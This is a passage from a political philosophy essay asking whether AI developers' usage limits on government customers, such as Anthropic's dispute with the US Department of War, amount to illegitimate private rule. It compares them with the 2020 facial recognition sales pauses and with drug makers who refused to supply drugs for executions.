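Gädeke quotes Laborde and Ronzoni's view that, in exceptional circumstances, breaching a state's "basic non-domination" might be necessary to minimise domination overall. They have in mind failed states and oppressive regimes. A developer's defender could extend the argument to a democracy whose legal limits on surveillance are far too weak, since giving the company a little power over the state would let millions of citizens escape a much greater power.

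Gädeke has three objections to arguments of this kind. First, the gains and losses are very hard to compare, partly because even an oppressive state may protect its people in other ways, such as by keeping the currency stable. Second, somebody has to decide whether the benefits are large enough, and if the powerful party decides alone, it is already dominating. Third, domination is an ongoing relationship, so nobody can use it on one problem and then end it. A developer that can stop a surveillance programme by shutting off a model can usually also stop the flood warnings that run on the same model.

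These objections are much stronger against a company that keeps control of its product than against one that declines to supply it. A limit that the customer knows about before signing, and that the company cannot enforce remotely, gives the company little power over anything else. Defenders can add that a legislature may be able to override the limit by law, which would put some check on the company's power. The limit would then force officials to ask for a public decision instead of acting on their own authority. That is a benefit from a republican point of view, but only if the public can find out about the limit and the legislature can act on it.

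### Does an unchecked check reduce domination?

Simpson describes a case that helps test the developer's claim. Three masters live near a slave. None is strong enough to interfere with him without help, but any two could together. One is eager to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse to help. Simpson argues that each of the kind masters dominates the slave, because the interference would begin if either changed their mind.

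Suppose a government wants to track everyone in the country but needs an AI model that only one developer can supply, and the developer refuses. By the same reasoning, the citizens' freedom from tracking depends on the developer's will. A test proposed by Niko Kolodny gives this result. It says that someone has power over you if they would succeed in interfering with you if they decided to, with everyone else's intentions unchanged. By this test the developer has power over the citizens, because the government is already willing and the tracking would go ahead if the developer agreed to help. The government does not, because the developer would still refuse.

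The refusal moves the domination from the government to the company. Citizens still benefit a lot, because nobody is tracking them and refusing does not by itself enable the company to do so. But the refusal can't give them the security that republicans want, because the company could change its policy next week. The protection is even weaker if other developers could supply the model.

Simpson then argues that republican freedom is impossible for anyone. In his next case, all three masters are kind. He thinks they still dominate the slave, because only their goodwill protects him and two of them could change their minds together. He compares the slave to a Dalit, from the bottom of the Indian caste system, who draws water at a village well where people might once have lynched him. The Dalit is safe because his neighbours have since rejected caste. But according to Pettit, goodwill and moral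 conviction cannot make someone free, because freedom requires an external check.

The same problem arises with the state. To be free from domination by their government, the people must be able to resist it. If they are strong enough to do that, they are also strong enough to crush any individual. Kolodny similarly asked in 2023 how any power could check the state without also dominating the people it was meant to protect.

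If Simpson and Kolodny are right that every check on the state eventually depends on somebody's goodwill, then it is a weak criticism of a developer to say that it can check the state without being checked itself. Republican theorists would need to explain why a company is a worse guardian than the electorate.

Pettit answers Kolodny with two distinctions, the first of which is between the possibility that some people will one day join together and harm you and the existence of a group that can harm you now. Strangers who have never organised, and don't know that others would support them, do not yet have that power. Similarly, an AI developer that might one day build a remote shutdown switch doesn't have the power of one that has already built it.

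Pettit also distinguishes groups that make plans from groups that only follow them. A town council can consider any danger and decide what to do about it. Lifeguards have a fixed set of responses to dangers such as a current carrying a swimmer out to sea. Pettit thinks the people of a democracy are like the lifeguards. Their constitution gives them ready-made ways to vote, protest and sue, but no plan for attacking a fellow citizen, and so no ability to do it together.

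Kolodny argued that the people could stop checking the state and let it persecute someone. Pettit replies that they have no shared plan for doing so. This seems too optimistic, because voters can elect a party that promises to persecute a minority, and elections already give them the shared plan they need. To stop that party, Pettit has to rely on courts and constitutional limits, which also depend on people willing to uphold them.

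Pettit's reply may answer Kolodny's objection as it applies to the people, but it doesn't help a developer, because a company is a plan-making body. Its leaders can consider a new situation, change the usage policy and instruct staff to carry out the decision. They can also stop restraining the state by signing a new contract.

A developer can become more like the lifeguards by agreeing to a few specific limits and giving up the power to add to them or reinterpret them. Pettit warns that lifeguards would also dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A contract that forbids "mass surveillance" and lets the developer alone decide what the phrase means gives the developer something close to that power.

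Kolodny thinks the deeper problem is not domination but subordination, by which he means being inferior to other people. On his view, a state cannot be subordinated, because only individuals can be ranked as inferior or superior. Citizens might still object that a few executives have more influence over a public decision than they do. This objection would be weaker if the executives' power was brief, narrow or easy to escape, so a state with several good suppliers has less to complain about. Pettit replies that, on Kolodny's account, a powerful person can end subordination just by refusing to use or welcome their power. A chief executive could then solve the problem while keeping the power to restrict the government's use of a model, which is a good reason to examine that power first.

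### Control during use and the right to contest

Whether the company could interfere at will while the product was in use depends on what it was technically able to do and on whether a contract or law stopped it. A promise not to interfere gives the customer little protection unless someone other than the company can enforce it. Interference includes slowing a service down, changing a model without telling the customer, and threatening to do either. Refusing to renew a contract is different because the customer can keep working while it looks for a replacement. But the difference may be very small if the contract ends before any replacement could be ready.

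*Could those affected contest the company's decision before someone outside it?* A court, an independent arbitrator or a regulator would count if it could change the outcome, but the company's own board would not. Pettit thinks people who lose a public decision should have good reason to see it as tough luck, and not necessarily as the result of someone's ill will. An independent hearing can give them such a reason.

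A company's power over how a government uses its models also affects other people. Soldiers may depend on a service that the company cuts off, and people under surveillance may depend on the company to keep its limits in place. A government may be able to sue under its contract when these people cannot, and they may not know that the contract exists.

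## When private power over public decisions is illegitimate

Voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions about surveillance or weapons. They can't remove the board of a company whose usage policy rules some of those decisions out. The democratic objection to Anthropic's limits on the US Department of War starts from this difference. It runs as follows:

1. What a military may do with a critical technology is a public decision.
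2. A developer's limits settle that decision.
3. The developer does not answer to the public.
4. So the limits are private rule, meaning that a private body that does not answer to the public settles a public decision.

Amodei more or less accepts the first and third premises. Conor McGlynn reports in Compact that Amodei conceded that nobody elected Anthropic and that Congress ought to act. Amodei defended the limits as a stopgap, arguing that Congress is slow and that Anthropic can judge what its own models do reliably.

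The second premise is true only if the developer has the right kind of power. A developer with a veto settles what the state does. One with agenda power settles it only in part, and one that merely dominates the state may not have settled anything yet. If another supplier is willing to do the work, the developer's limits determine only what its own product does.

Whether an unelected company like Anthropic is ruling the public depends on the market for AI models, so the answer can change from one year to the next. Critics of Anthropic often skip this question and conclude that the company is ruling the public because nobody elected it.

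### Pressure for law, and embedded suppliers

Gantt argues that private limits weaken the pressure for public ones. When a contract quietly restricts an agency, nobody protests, no legislator calls a hearing, and the people who would have demanded a law have less to gain from one. Voters also learn less about the administration when the Department accepts Anthropic's terms than when it openly refuses to write rules for autonomous weapons. For Gantt, "the illusion of protection is more dangerous than its visible absence". That illusion can do damage even when other suppliers are ready to do the forbidden work, so his argument works even if the second premise is false.

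Gantt's evidence is historical. After Watergate, a Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee exposed domestic surveillance by the CIA and FBI, the public was outraged, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. This shows that exposure can lead to a law, but not that a private limit has ever prevented one, and the people the agencies watched before 1978 might have wanted some protection in the meantime. The Anthropic dispute supports his argument only in part. The two prohibitions were in the Department's terms before the public argument began, which fits his picture of quiet contracts, but the company's refusal to drop them then produced what he himself calls a spectacle.

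Gantt also thinks the limits are easy to undo, because a new chief executive or board could revise them without telling anyone. He points out that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to deploy. The company also filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and he expects this to make costly principles harder to keep. He is less convincing when he argues that Anthropic displaces democracy "more completely than any lobbyist" because it claims to act for everyone. A usage policy binds only the company's customers, while a successful lobbyist changes the law for the whole country.

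The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects on different grounds in a brief it filed in April 2026 supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026) summarises the brief in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*. AFPI argues that officials who answer to the public must make decisions about war, and that a company that sells itself as indispensable to national defence cannot then decide when the country may use its technology. It also argues that once a supplier is intertwined with military operations, the government may treat conditions on its product as a security concern.

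After a California judge ruled for Anthropic in August, Thayer (2026) conceded in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he wrote that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The judge had found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Fortune, 2026). AFPI doesn't think sabotage matters much, because a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk whatever it intends.

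This argument is about domination, and it is a good one against a company that can switch off or change a model in use. Anthropic could do neither to the models it had delivered to the Department, so the argument can apply only to the written conditions. But Thayer concedes that a company may refuse to sell at all, and it is hard to see why selling for all but two purposes is worse when it leaves the state with more. AFPI's best answer is that an army that has built its systems around one product stops looking for others. That would be a serious complaint against a supplier that added conditions only after its customer had come to rely on it.

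### Is declining to sell a way of governing?

Defenders of the company say that a seller who turns down work isn't governing anyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) offers a way to test this claim. Anderson thinks government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions, whether or not a state is involved. Government is private when those who take the orders have no say in them and no standing to demand a justification. Her main example is the American employer, who can often fire workers for what they say or do outside working hours. She thinks the freedom to quit doesn't solve the problem, just as the freedom to emigrate doesn't make a dictatorship a democracy.

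By this standard, a usage policy is a fairly limited form of government. It covers only what the customer does with the developer's product, whereas an employer's power can extend to a worker's whole life. The Department could run a surveillance programme with other software and still comply with Anthropic's terms. A developer would come much closer to governing if it refused to supply any agency that carried out mass surveillance by any means, because it would then be using access to its product to control conduct that didn't involve it.

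Anderson's point about quitting does count against the reply that the state keeps its other options, though, if leaving the supplier would be ruinous.

Another reply is that a supplier may refuse, as a matter of conscience, to take part in what it thinks wrong, even if its refusal would change nothing. In *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, Mills and Saprai (2018) consider suppliers who withdraw trade on such grounds when a contract is already in force. That is a harder case than declining to sign, because the supplier has also given its word.

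One test of whether a company is acting from conscience is whether it would accept someone else doing the work. A printer who won't print a party's leaflets but gives the party another printer's address is only declining to take part, while a printer who buys up all the paper in town is trying to stop the leaflets. Amodei's offer to help the Department move to another supplier looks like the first printer's behaviour. His arguments are more mixed, since his doubts about reliability concerned his own product but his objection to mass surveillance applied to any supplier's.

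### Who has the standing to decide

Chiara Cordelli's *The Privatized State* (2020) draws on Kant to argue that it matters who makes a public decision, even when the decision is a good one. For Cordelli, privatisation is wrong because it makes people's rights and duties depend on "the merely unilateral will of private actors" (quoted in Maffettone, *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, 2024). People are free in her sense only if they are independent of one another, and they lose that independence when a private party determines what they are entitled to. If a government hires a firm to assess claims for disability benefit, the claimants' rights then depend on a firm that has no standing to define them, even if it assesses every claim correctly.

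Cordelli writes about companies that do the state's work for it. Her argument doesn't fit very well when a developer merely refuses a use, because the developer isn't deciding who gets benefits. It applies better to a developer whose software sorts an agency's requests into permitted intelligence work and forbidden domestic surveillance, because that developer is deciding, request by request, how far people's privacy extends.

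Maffettone doubts that private decisions are always the problem. He argues that claimants who could choose among twenty assessment firms might have more power than those facing a single government office. He also gives more weight to results than Cordelli does, remarking that claimants want a quick and fair assessment and don't much care who issues it.

His argument has a limit when the customer is the state. Competition among schools gives power to parents because they choose the school. Competition among AI developers gives power to the agency that buys the model, but not to the people whose records the agency wants to search, who choose neither the developer nor the terms. Competition is therefore a reply to the objection that a company is ruling the state, but it doesn't help citizens who fear the state.

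If a company did not decide how the government may use its model, the decision would often fall to a government department rather than the legislature. Officials, not Congress, wrote both the demand for all-lawful-uses clauses and the directive on autonomous weapons. Officials answer to an elected president, which no company does, but *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that policymaking by officials faces legitimacy problems similar to those Cordelli finds in privatisation, because a people governed this way may not be ruling itself.

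### Cooperating with democratic choices

Companies can also frustrate a democracy without making any decision on its behalf. Christiano (2010), in *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital*, argues that firms must cooperate with the aims of a democratic assembly even where the law doesn't compel them and it costs them some profit. Emma Saunders-Hastings explains his reasoning in a chapter of Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen's *Wealth and Power*. In a large democracy, citizens choose the aims, and politicians and officials choose feasible policies to achieve them. If companies threaten to move abroad when a government proposes a regulation, they make the policy too costly to pursue and put one of the citizens' aims out of reach, even though they haven't broken a law or bribed anyone.

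On this view, a developer that could veto a policy the legislature had openly adopted would have a duty to think hard before doing so. But the duty is to aims that citizens have chosen, and a department's wish to keep every lawful use open isn't obviously such an aim unless Congress has voted for the particular programme. Christiano himself accepts limits to the requirement.

Saunders-Hastings extends the argument to companies and donors who mean well. She thinks economic power becomes undemocratic, even when its results are good, if it gives its owners a disproportionate say in choosing public policies or undermines policies that people have chosen democratically, including by blocking options. When Detroit was bankrupt, charitable foundations helped to rescue city workers' pensions on several conditions, including that the city's art museum pass to an independent non-profit. Elected officials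 accepted the deal, and art lovers may be pleased with it, but it took the museum permanently out of the city's control. A usage policy is also a conditional offer, but a government that accepts one can buy a different model when the contract ends.

Saunders-Hastings views companies that restrain themselves more favorably than companies that take on public responsibilities. A firm that chooses not to pollute when the law allows it gives up profit without usurping anyone's authority. Whether a developer that refuses to sell a surveillance tool is more like that firm or the Detroit foundations seems to depend on whether the government can buy the tool elsewhere. If it can, the refusal costs the developer money and leaves the state's choices much as they were, so it looks like restraint. If there is no other supplier, the developer blocks a policy by refusing, even if its reasons are the same.

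Saunders-Hastings admits that this is harder when it is doubtful how democratic the government itself is. Major League Baseball moved its 2021 All-Star Game out of Georgia after the state passed a restrictive voting law. Critics accused the league of using economic power against an elected legislature, but the league could have replied that the law itself damaged democracy. Saunders-Hastings sees strong reasons against inviting corporations to judge which laws deserve respect. As a partial solution, she suggests asking whether a company seeks the public's approval or tries to bypass it. A published usage policy does fairly well on this test, and a prohibition in an unpublished contract does worse. Training a model to steer officials away from an option without telling them would fail it completely.

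### Should market pressure be provisional?

The philosopher Waheed Hussain proposed much stricter conditions in a 2012 article on ethical consumerism. He worried that boycotting companies to change their behavior was a form of vigilantism. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* illustrates the puzzle. If consumers may press companies to treat animals better, may they also press pharmacies not to stock the morning-after pill? Similarly, people who admire Anthropic's limits can ask whether a developer may forbid a government to use its models to enforce environmental law.

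Hussain's answer was that people may use market power for public ends only as a kind of informal preparation for lawmaking. Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, sets out his six conditions, which in plainer words are these:

1. The pressure deprives nobody of basic liberties.
2. It serves a reasonable view of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue.
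4. A representative and deliberative process guides the pressure.
5. That process produces standards and arguments that could become law.
6. The whole effort aims to raise awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue before the legislature.

These conditions make market pressure provisional. Even if people are right to oppose nuclear power, for example, they may not use a boycott simply to make it too expensive to build. Hussain thought citizens should decide such matters as equals, and buying power is very unequal. He also pointed out that market power rests on property and contract laws that the state enforces by coercion, so anyone who uses that power for political ends owes the public a justification. He made an exception for terrible injustices, but thought that in most wealthy democracies people should leave the last word to formal politics.

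His reasons seem to apply more strongly to AI developers than to shoppers. A single shopper who boycotts a coffee brand has almost no power, while a developer with few rivals has a great deal, and a handful of executives can decide how to use it.

MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they are willing to call "market vigilantism". They count paying more for fair-trade coffee and threatening to withhold purchases over wrongful conduct, like activism, volunteering and donation, as ways to improve the world. We don't ask people to consult a representative sample of the public before they join a march or give money to a campaign, so a defender of Hussain's conditions has to explain why buying and selling should be different.

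*The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, by Fink and Schubert, argues that Hussain's position is incoherent because he exempts people who buy on price and quality alone from his democratic requirements. The exemption would have an odd result if it were applied to suppliers. A developer that turned down the Pentagon on principle would have to meet six conditions, while one that did so because the paperwork was unprofitable would owe nobody an explanation, even though the Pentagon would go without the model in both cases.

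Hassoun accepts that democracy matters but doesn't think it always comes first. Loggers might destroy an ancient forest, for example, before legislators finish debating whether to protect it. She thinks that under just institutions, people may buy what they like within the rules. Under unjust ones, they may use their purchases to promote change, within moral constraints, but the change must actually be good, not just sincerely believed to be. That requirement is reasonable as ethics but doesn't help much in a political dispute, because Hegseth and Amodei would each say that they had met it.

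The most sensible position may be that private actors should face stricter conditions as their power over public decisions grows. Hussain's conditions are too much to ask of someone choosing coffee, and probably of a developer that the state could replace in a week. They are closer to right for a company whose refusal would stop a public programme. Such a company should at least state publicly what it is refusing and why, and give way if the legislature then decides the question properly. It could still decline to do the work on grounds of conscience, but it should not try to stop the state from getting the work done another way.

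### The pauses on facial recognition

In 2020, two large technology companies tried something like a provisional limit on police use of facial recognition. On 10 June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for a year (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). Amazon said this would give Congress time to regulate the technology. The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

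Amazon's moratorium was narrower than the headlines suggested. The company told Computer Weekly that it covered police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Rekognition has many other functions, some of which analyse images and video without comparing faces. When the magazine asked about the FBI, Amazon said that a Justice Department disclosure did not show the bureau violating the moratorium.

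Other vendors kept supplying police with facial recognition during the pauses. IBM also paused its sales, but Pisani reported for the Associated Press in 2021 that most police departments used lesser-known firms for face-scanning. The three companies therefore could not stop police from using the technology, and their pauses did not amount to private rule over a public decision. For the same reason, the pauses gave limited protection to anyone worried about being misidentified.

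By May 2021 Congress had not passed the law Amazon said it was waiting for and did not seem close to doing so, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*, although some states and cities had passed bans or restrictions. King County in Washington, which includes Amazon's home city of Seattle, was considering its own ban. This is some evidence against the strong form of Gantt's claim, since local pressure for law continued for a year after the pauses began, but it can't show whether Congress would have moved faster without the pauses.

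Amazon then extended its pause "until further notice" without saying why or for how long, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). McGrath's *Why Amazon's indefinite ban on facial recognition isn't a real win* reported civil rights groups' complaint that the company could resume sales whenever it liked. In June 2024 Amazon said it was still keeping to the moratorium. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* described a British lawsuit in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, claimed that Amazon had sold Rekognition services to UK police. Amazon denied letting police use face comparison.

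The original pause did fairly well against Hussain's conditions. It took away nobody's liberties, concerned a matter on which Congress had not legislated, and was meant to get Congress to do so. It did worse on process, because Amazon made the decision itself and a simple halt to sales gives legislators no draft rule to adopt.

The extension showed that the idea of a provisional limit doesn't settle what a company should do when it has asked the legislature to decide and the legislature does nothing. Congress might have been content to let police use the technology, in which case Amazon should have gone back to selling it. Or Congress might not have got round to the question, in which case the pause could last for ever and still count as provisional. Hussain's conditions don't include a way to tell these cases apart. A company could reduce the problem by announcing beforehand what it will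 do if no law comes, and by giving public reasons each time it renews the limit. Amazon did neither when it removed the end date.

### Making vetoes binding and reviewable

By contrast, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for stronger ethical vetoes in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They want universities and other research institutions to have formal authority to stop the transfer or deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of military abuse. They argue that ethics statements and voluntary codes fail because responsibility is spread across so many people that nobody has both the power and the duty to stop anything, and because institutions that hold back lose money to those that don't.

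They support this with a small model. If n actors share responsibility and each coordinates with the others with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n. With six actors and α at 0.95, that is about 13 per cent. The formula shows how responsibility could diminish along a chain of organisations. The model sets the share at 100 per cent by definition when there is a binding veto, so it gives no evidence that a veto would work.

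Sahoo and colleagues would limit the veto to risks listed in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, or mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities. In one example, a university committee has three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Five of the eight must agree to a veto within 30 days, and the committee publishes its reasons. Researchers can appeal to a separate board that includes outside experts, and the committee reviews every veto once a year. Sahoo and colleagues say that the veto should leave publication free, but one of their sample grant conditions requires committee review before publication.

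A committee like this is much closer to Pettit's lifeguards than a chief executive is, because it has a fixed list of dangers and can't act on new ones at will. A developer could adopt most of this design for its usage policy, with a published list of prohibitions, written reasons, an outside appeal and a yearly review. This would address some of the worry about arbitrary power, and the yearly review would have suited Amazon's pause well.

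Sahoo and colleagues address the question of who appointed these committees by proposing elections within research communities or transparent appointments, fixed terms, public meetings, and control by the communities that military AI is most likely to harm. This would give a voice to people who usually have none. But it may not answer the democratic objection, because the committee still wouldn't be answerable to the whole electorate, which includes people who want their army to have the weapon.

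Sahoo and colleagues cite nuclear inspections, ethics boards for medical research, and export controls as precedents. In all three, the power to refuse comes from public law: a treaty, federal regulations that bind institutions receiving research money, or a government licensing system. They are good models for a veto that a legislature creates and can take away, but they lend much less support to one that a university or company gives itself.

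## Drug makers that refused to supply executions

American prisons have long executed people with ordinary hospital drugs. Between 2011 and 2016, the makers of those drugs closed off the supply, until no federally approved manufacturer allowed its products to be used in executions. The drug makers mostly sold through wholesalers, so they had little control over where their products ended up. An AI developer has a similar problem when a government uses its model through a partner's platform.

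### Closing the supply

A lethal injection typically begins with an anaesthetic, and other drugs then stop the prisoner's breathing and heart. According to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011), 34 of the 35 states that executed by injection used the same anaesthetic, sodium thiopental, and Hospira was the only American company that made it.

The first shortage began because Hospira had trouble getting thiopental's active ingredient, not because it objected to executions, according to its spokesman in Live Science's *Company Ceases Manufacture of Death Penalty Drug*. The company planned to resume production in Italy, which has no death penalty, but the Italian authorities insisted that it control the drug through to the end user, and Hospira could not promise that. Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit* reported that the company left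 the thiopental market in January 2011 because it feared Italy would hold it liable if a prison obtained the drug. The decision surprised even campaigners, and in Hands Off Cain's *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011), the group's secretary said that a clause in the sales contracts limiting the drug to medical use would have been enough.

Hospira objected for years to the use of its drug in executions, but the executions continued. The drug became unavailable only when a foreign government put pressure on the company.

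States soon replaced thiopental with pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use to treat epilepsy. In January 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck, the drug's only licensed supplier in the United States, asked Ohio and Oklahoma not to use it in executions. The request had little effect. By June seven states had carried out executions with pentobarbital, according to Amnesty International USA.

From July, Lundbeck supplied pentobarbital only through a specialty pharmacy programme, which refused orders from prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections. Buyers had to sign a form promising not to pass the drug on (PharmaTimes, *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA*, 2011). The company had never sold directly to prisons, so its chief executive did not guarantee that the change would stop them from getting the drug.

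European governments added public law to these private rules. The British government had already imposed its own export control. In an April 2011 letter published by the UK Parliament (2011), it asked for an EU-wide control because traders could get round one country's rules by moving drugs through another. Stafford reported that Germany's drug industry agreed to block thiopental exports for executions at the health minister's request. In December, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011) put thiopental and similar anaesthetics under export control. Carreau (2012) explained in *European Union tightens rules on export of death drug* that the Commission did not impose a complete ban because hospitals need these drugs.

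In May 2016, Pfizer, which had bought Hospira the year before, announced that it would sell seven products only to selected buyers who agreed not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. With that, all 25 approved makers of potential execution drugs had declared their opposition to that use, according to Dyer (2016), in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*. Another maker wrote restrictions into its standard contracts and got written assurances from certain purchasers, according to its statement in Reprieve's *Exposing the myth of the “humane execution”*. In 2017, Pfizer demanded that Nevada return a drug that the state had obtained despite the company's restrictions and planned to use in an execution, according to News Sniffer's *Nevada judge stalls execution after company objects to use of its drug*.

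### Why it took all of them

These contracts bound the wholesalers, not the prisons. They could work because a wholesaler that broke one to fill a small prison order risked losing a supplier whose drugs its hospital customers needed.

But no company could cut off the supply alone. When Hospira left, states switched to other drugs within months. As the blocking model would suggest, only a joint refusal cut off the approved drugs, and any one of the 25 makers could have ended the cutoff by selling to prisons.

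Drug makers would have earned very little from selling drugs for executions, because a few dozen executions a year use only tiny quantities. A company that supplied them also risked its reputation and possibly its business in Europe. This probably explains why the makers kept refusing without a general agreement among themselves. AI developers have much more to gain from selling when others refuse, because a defence ministry can be a large customer.

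### What the states did next

Some states turned to compounding pharmacies, which prepare drugs without federal approval. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) named Virginia as one of these states. The compounders' trade association opposed involvement in executions, but its position did not bind every pharmacy.

States also passed laws hiding who supplied their drugs, which made it harder for campaigners to pressure suppliers and for makers to trace how their drugs reached executions. The secrecy has since grown. In the first half of 2026 the Death Penalty Information Center (2026), a nonprofit that collects data on capital punishment and criticises how states apply it, recorded bans on media witnesses and new laws meant to avoid judicial review. In November Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit, although his lawyers and some state legislators had asked for a pause over concerns about the drug supplier,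 according to the Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026).

States kept using pentobarbital for executions. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reported that Texas used it in November 2026 and that Tennessee used it in September in a failed attempt to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses.

Other states changed their execution methods. Alabama became the first state to execute with nitrogen gas in 2024, and Louisiana followed in 2025. Also in 2025, South Carolina carried out the country's first firing squad executions in 15 years (Missouri Catholic Conference, *U.S. Executions Rise in 2025 Amid Shifting Public Opinion*, 2026). The Army used a firing squad in December 2026 to execute Nidal Hasan for the 2009 shootings at Fort Hood. Hegseth had recommended that method (Slayton, *Army executes Nidal Hasan by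 firing squad*, 2026), so the case is weak evidence of how the drug shortage affected execution methods.

Prisoners may have suffered from some of these substitutions. In 2011 the Harvard medical professor David Waisel warned that doctors had no clinical experience of using pentobarbital to induce anaesthesia. One nitrogen execution in Alabama lasted nearly 40 minutes, according to the Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). If blamed, the companies can fairly reply that the states chose these methods and could have stopped executing people instead. But a customer who is refused is still likely to look for a substitute, which may be worse for the people the refusal was meant to help.

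### What the execution counts show

The figures to 2025 come from the Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). The 2026 figure is the 39 executions in the Center's database by 20 November plus those on 1 and 5 December.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
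| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | at least 41 |

Executions were falling before any drug maker cut off its supply, from a peak of 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010. They then fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016. The average drop was just under five a year in both periods, though in percentage terms the later fall was about twice as fast. These counts are compatible with the shortage having some effect or almost none.

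The ACLU also points out that yearly execution numbers have reflected cases that prosecutors and juries decided decades earlier. New death sentences fell from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 23 in 2025, a decline that would eventually have reduced executions whatever the drug companies did. The low of 11 executions in 2021 came during the pandemic.

The rise since then has other likely causes. Florida carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025 and another 21 in 2026 by 1 December. It still executes by injection, so it evidently has drugs. The Center's director, Robin Maher, blamed the rise on pressure from the Trump administration in Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has said he wants justice for families who have waited decades, according to KSL's *Florida conducts record 20th execution of 2026* (2026).

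National totals show that the refusal did not end executions, and that a determined state could nearly double the national number while every approved maker still objected. Finding out how many executions the shortage delayed or prevented would require each state's record of postponed executions and the reasons for them.

### Alvogen's order in Nevada

In 2018 Nevada planned to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals and wanted to die, with three drugs: the sedative midazolam, the opioid fentanyl and a paralytic. The drug company Alvogen had written to state officials in April that it opposed the use of its midazolam in executions, but Nevada got some anyway. Alvogen's lawyer said the state had deceived the company by having the drug shipped to a pharmacy in Las Vegas, not to the prison in Ely where the execution was to take place.

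Alvogen sued on 10 July, the day before the scheduled execution. About nine hours before Dozier was due to die, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez temporarily barred the state from using the company's midazolam. According to Amnesty International USA (2018), she found that Alvogen would otherwise suffer "irreparable harm to its reputation". PBS reported that she relied on the April letter in finding that the company had a reasonable probability of winning. Death Penalty Focus' *Pharma lawsuit stops Dozier execution in Nevada* called this the first time a drug company had blocked an execution.

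Reprieve, a human rights group based in London, said the ruling affirmed that makers of medicines "have a right to decide how their products are used", but the judge's later decision suggests a much narrower right. After a hearing in September, she granted Alvogen a longer injunction but denied injunctions to Sandoz and Hikma, two other drug makers. She was "disturbed" by how Nevada had bought the paralytic and called its acquisition of the fentanyl illegitimate. But the two companies had not shown that they had sales controls with the distributor when the state bought their drugs, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

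The court protected Alvogen's commercial interest in its reputation and in enforcing sales restrictions that it had set up and told the state about. It did not recognize a general right to decide how others use one's product, which would have protected all three companies, since they all objected to the same execution. The orders were preliminary, based on what Alvogen was likely to prove, and did not depend on Dozier's rights or on whether Nevada should have a death penalty.

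### The "guerrilla war"

In April 2015 the Supreme Court heard a case from three Oklahoma prisoners who argued that midazolam might not keep them unconscious. Justice Samuel Alito turned the argument to why the state was using midazolam. In remarks reprinted by Above the Law (2015), he said opponents of the death penalty were free to persuade legislatures to abolish it or to ask the Court to overrule it. He asked whether, until a legislature or the Court did so, judges should tolerate "a guerrilla war against the death penalty" that made the drugs impossible to obtain.

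A law professor objected in *Justices Alito and Scalia Liken Death Penalty Opponents to Terrorists* (Dorf on Law, 2015) that the prisoners had not hired the campaigners, so there was no good reason to hold the campaigners' conduct against them. That seems right as a defence of the prisoners, but it doesn't address Alito's larger complaint that people who had failed to persuade legislatures to abolish the death penalty were trying to prevent executions by cutting off the supply of drugs.

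The companies described their aims differently from Alito. Pfizer said that it made products "to enhance and save the lives of the patients we serve" and objected to their use in lethal injections. Hospira cited legal liability, and Alvogen cited its reputation. A company could have all of these reasons for staying out of executions and still accept that a state may execute people by some other means. Alito's description fits the campaigners better, since many of them wanted abolition, as did the EU.

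Still, the companies' modest reasons do not answer his point about the effect. If 25 makers each decline to take part, the state loses the product as completely as if they had conspired. The refusals would also make poor provisional limits, because legislatures in the states concerned had already decided to keep the death penalty and the companies set no condition for resuming sales.

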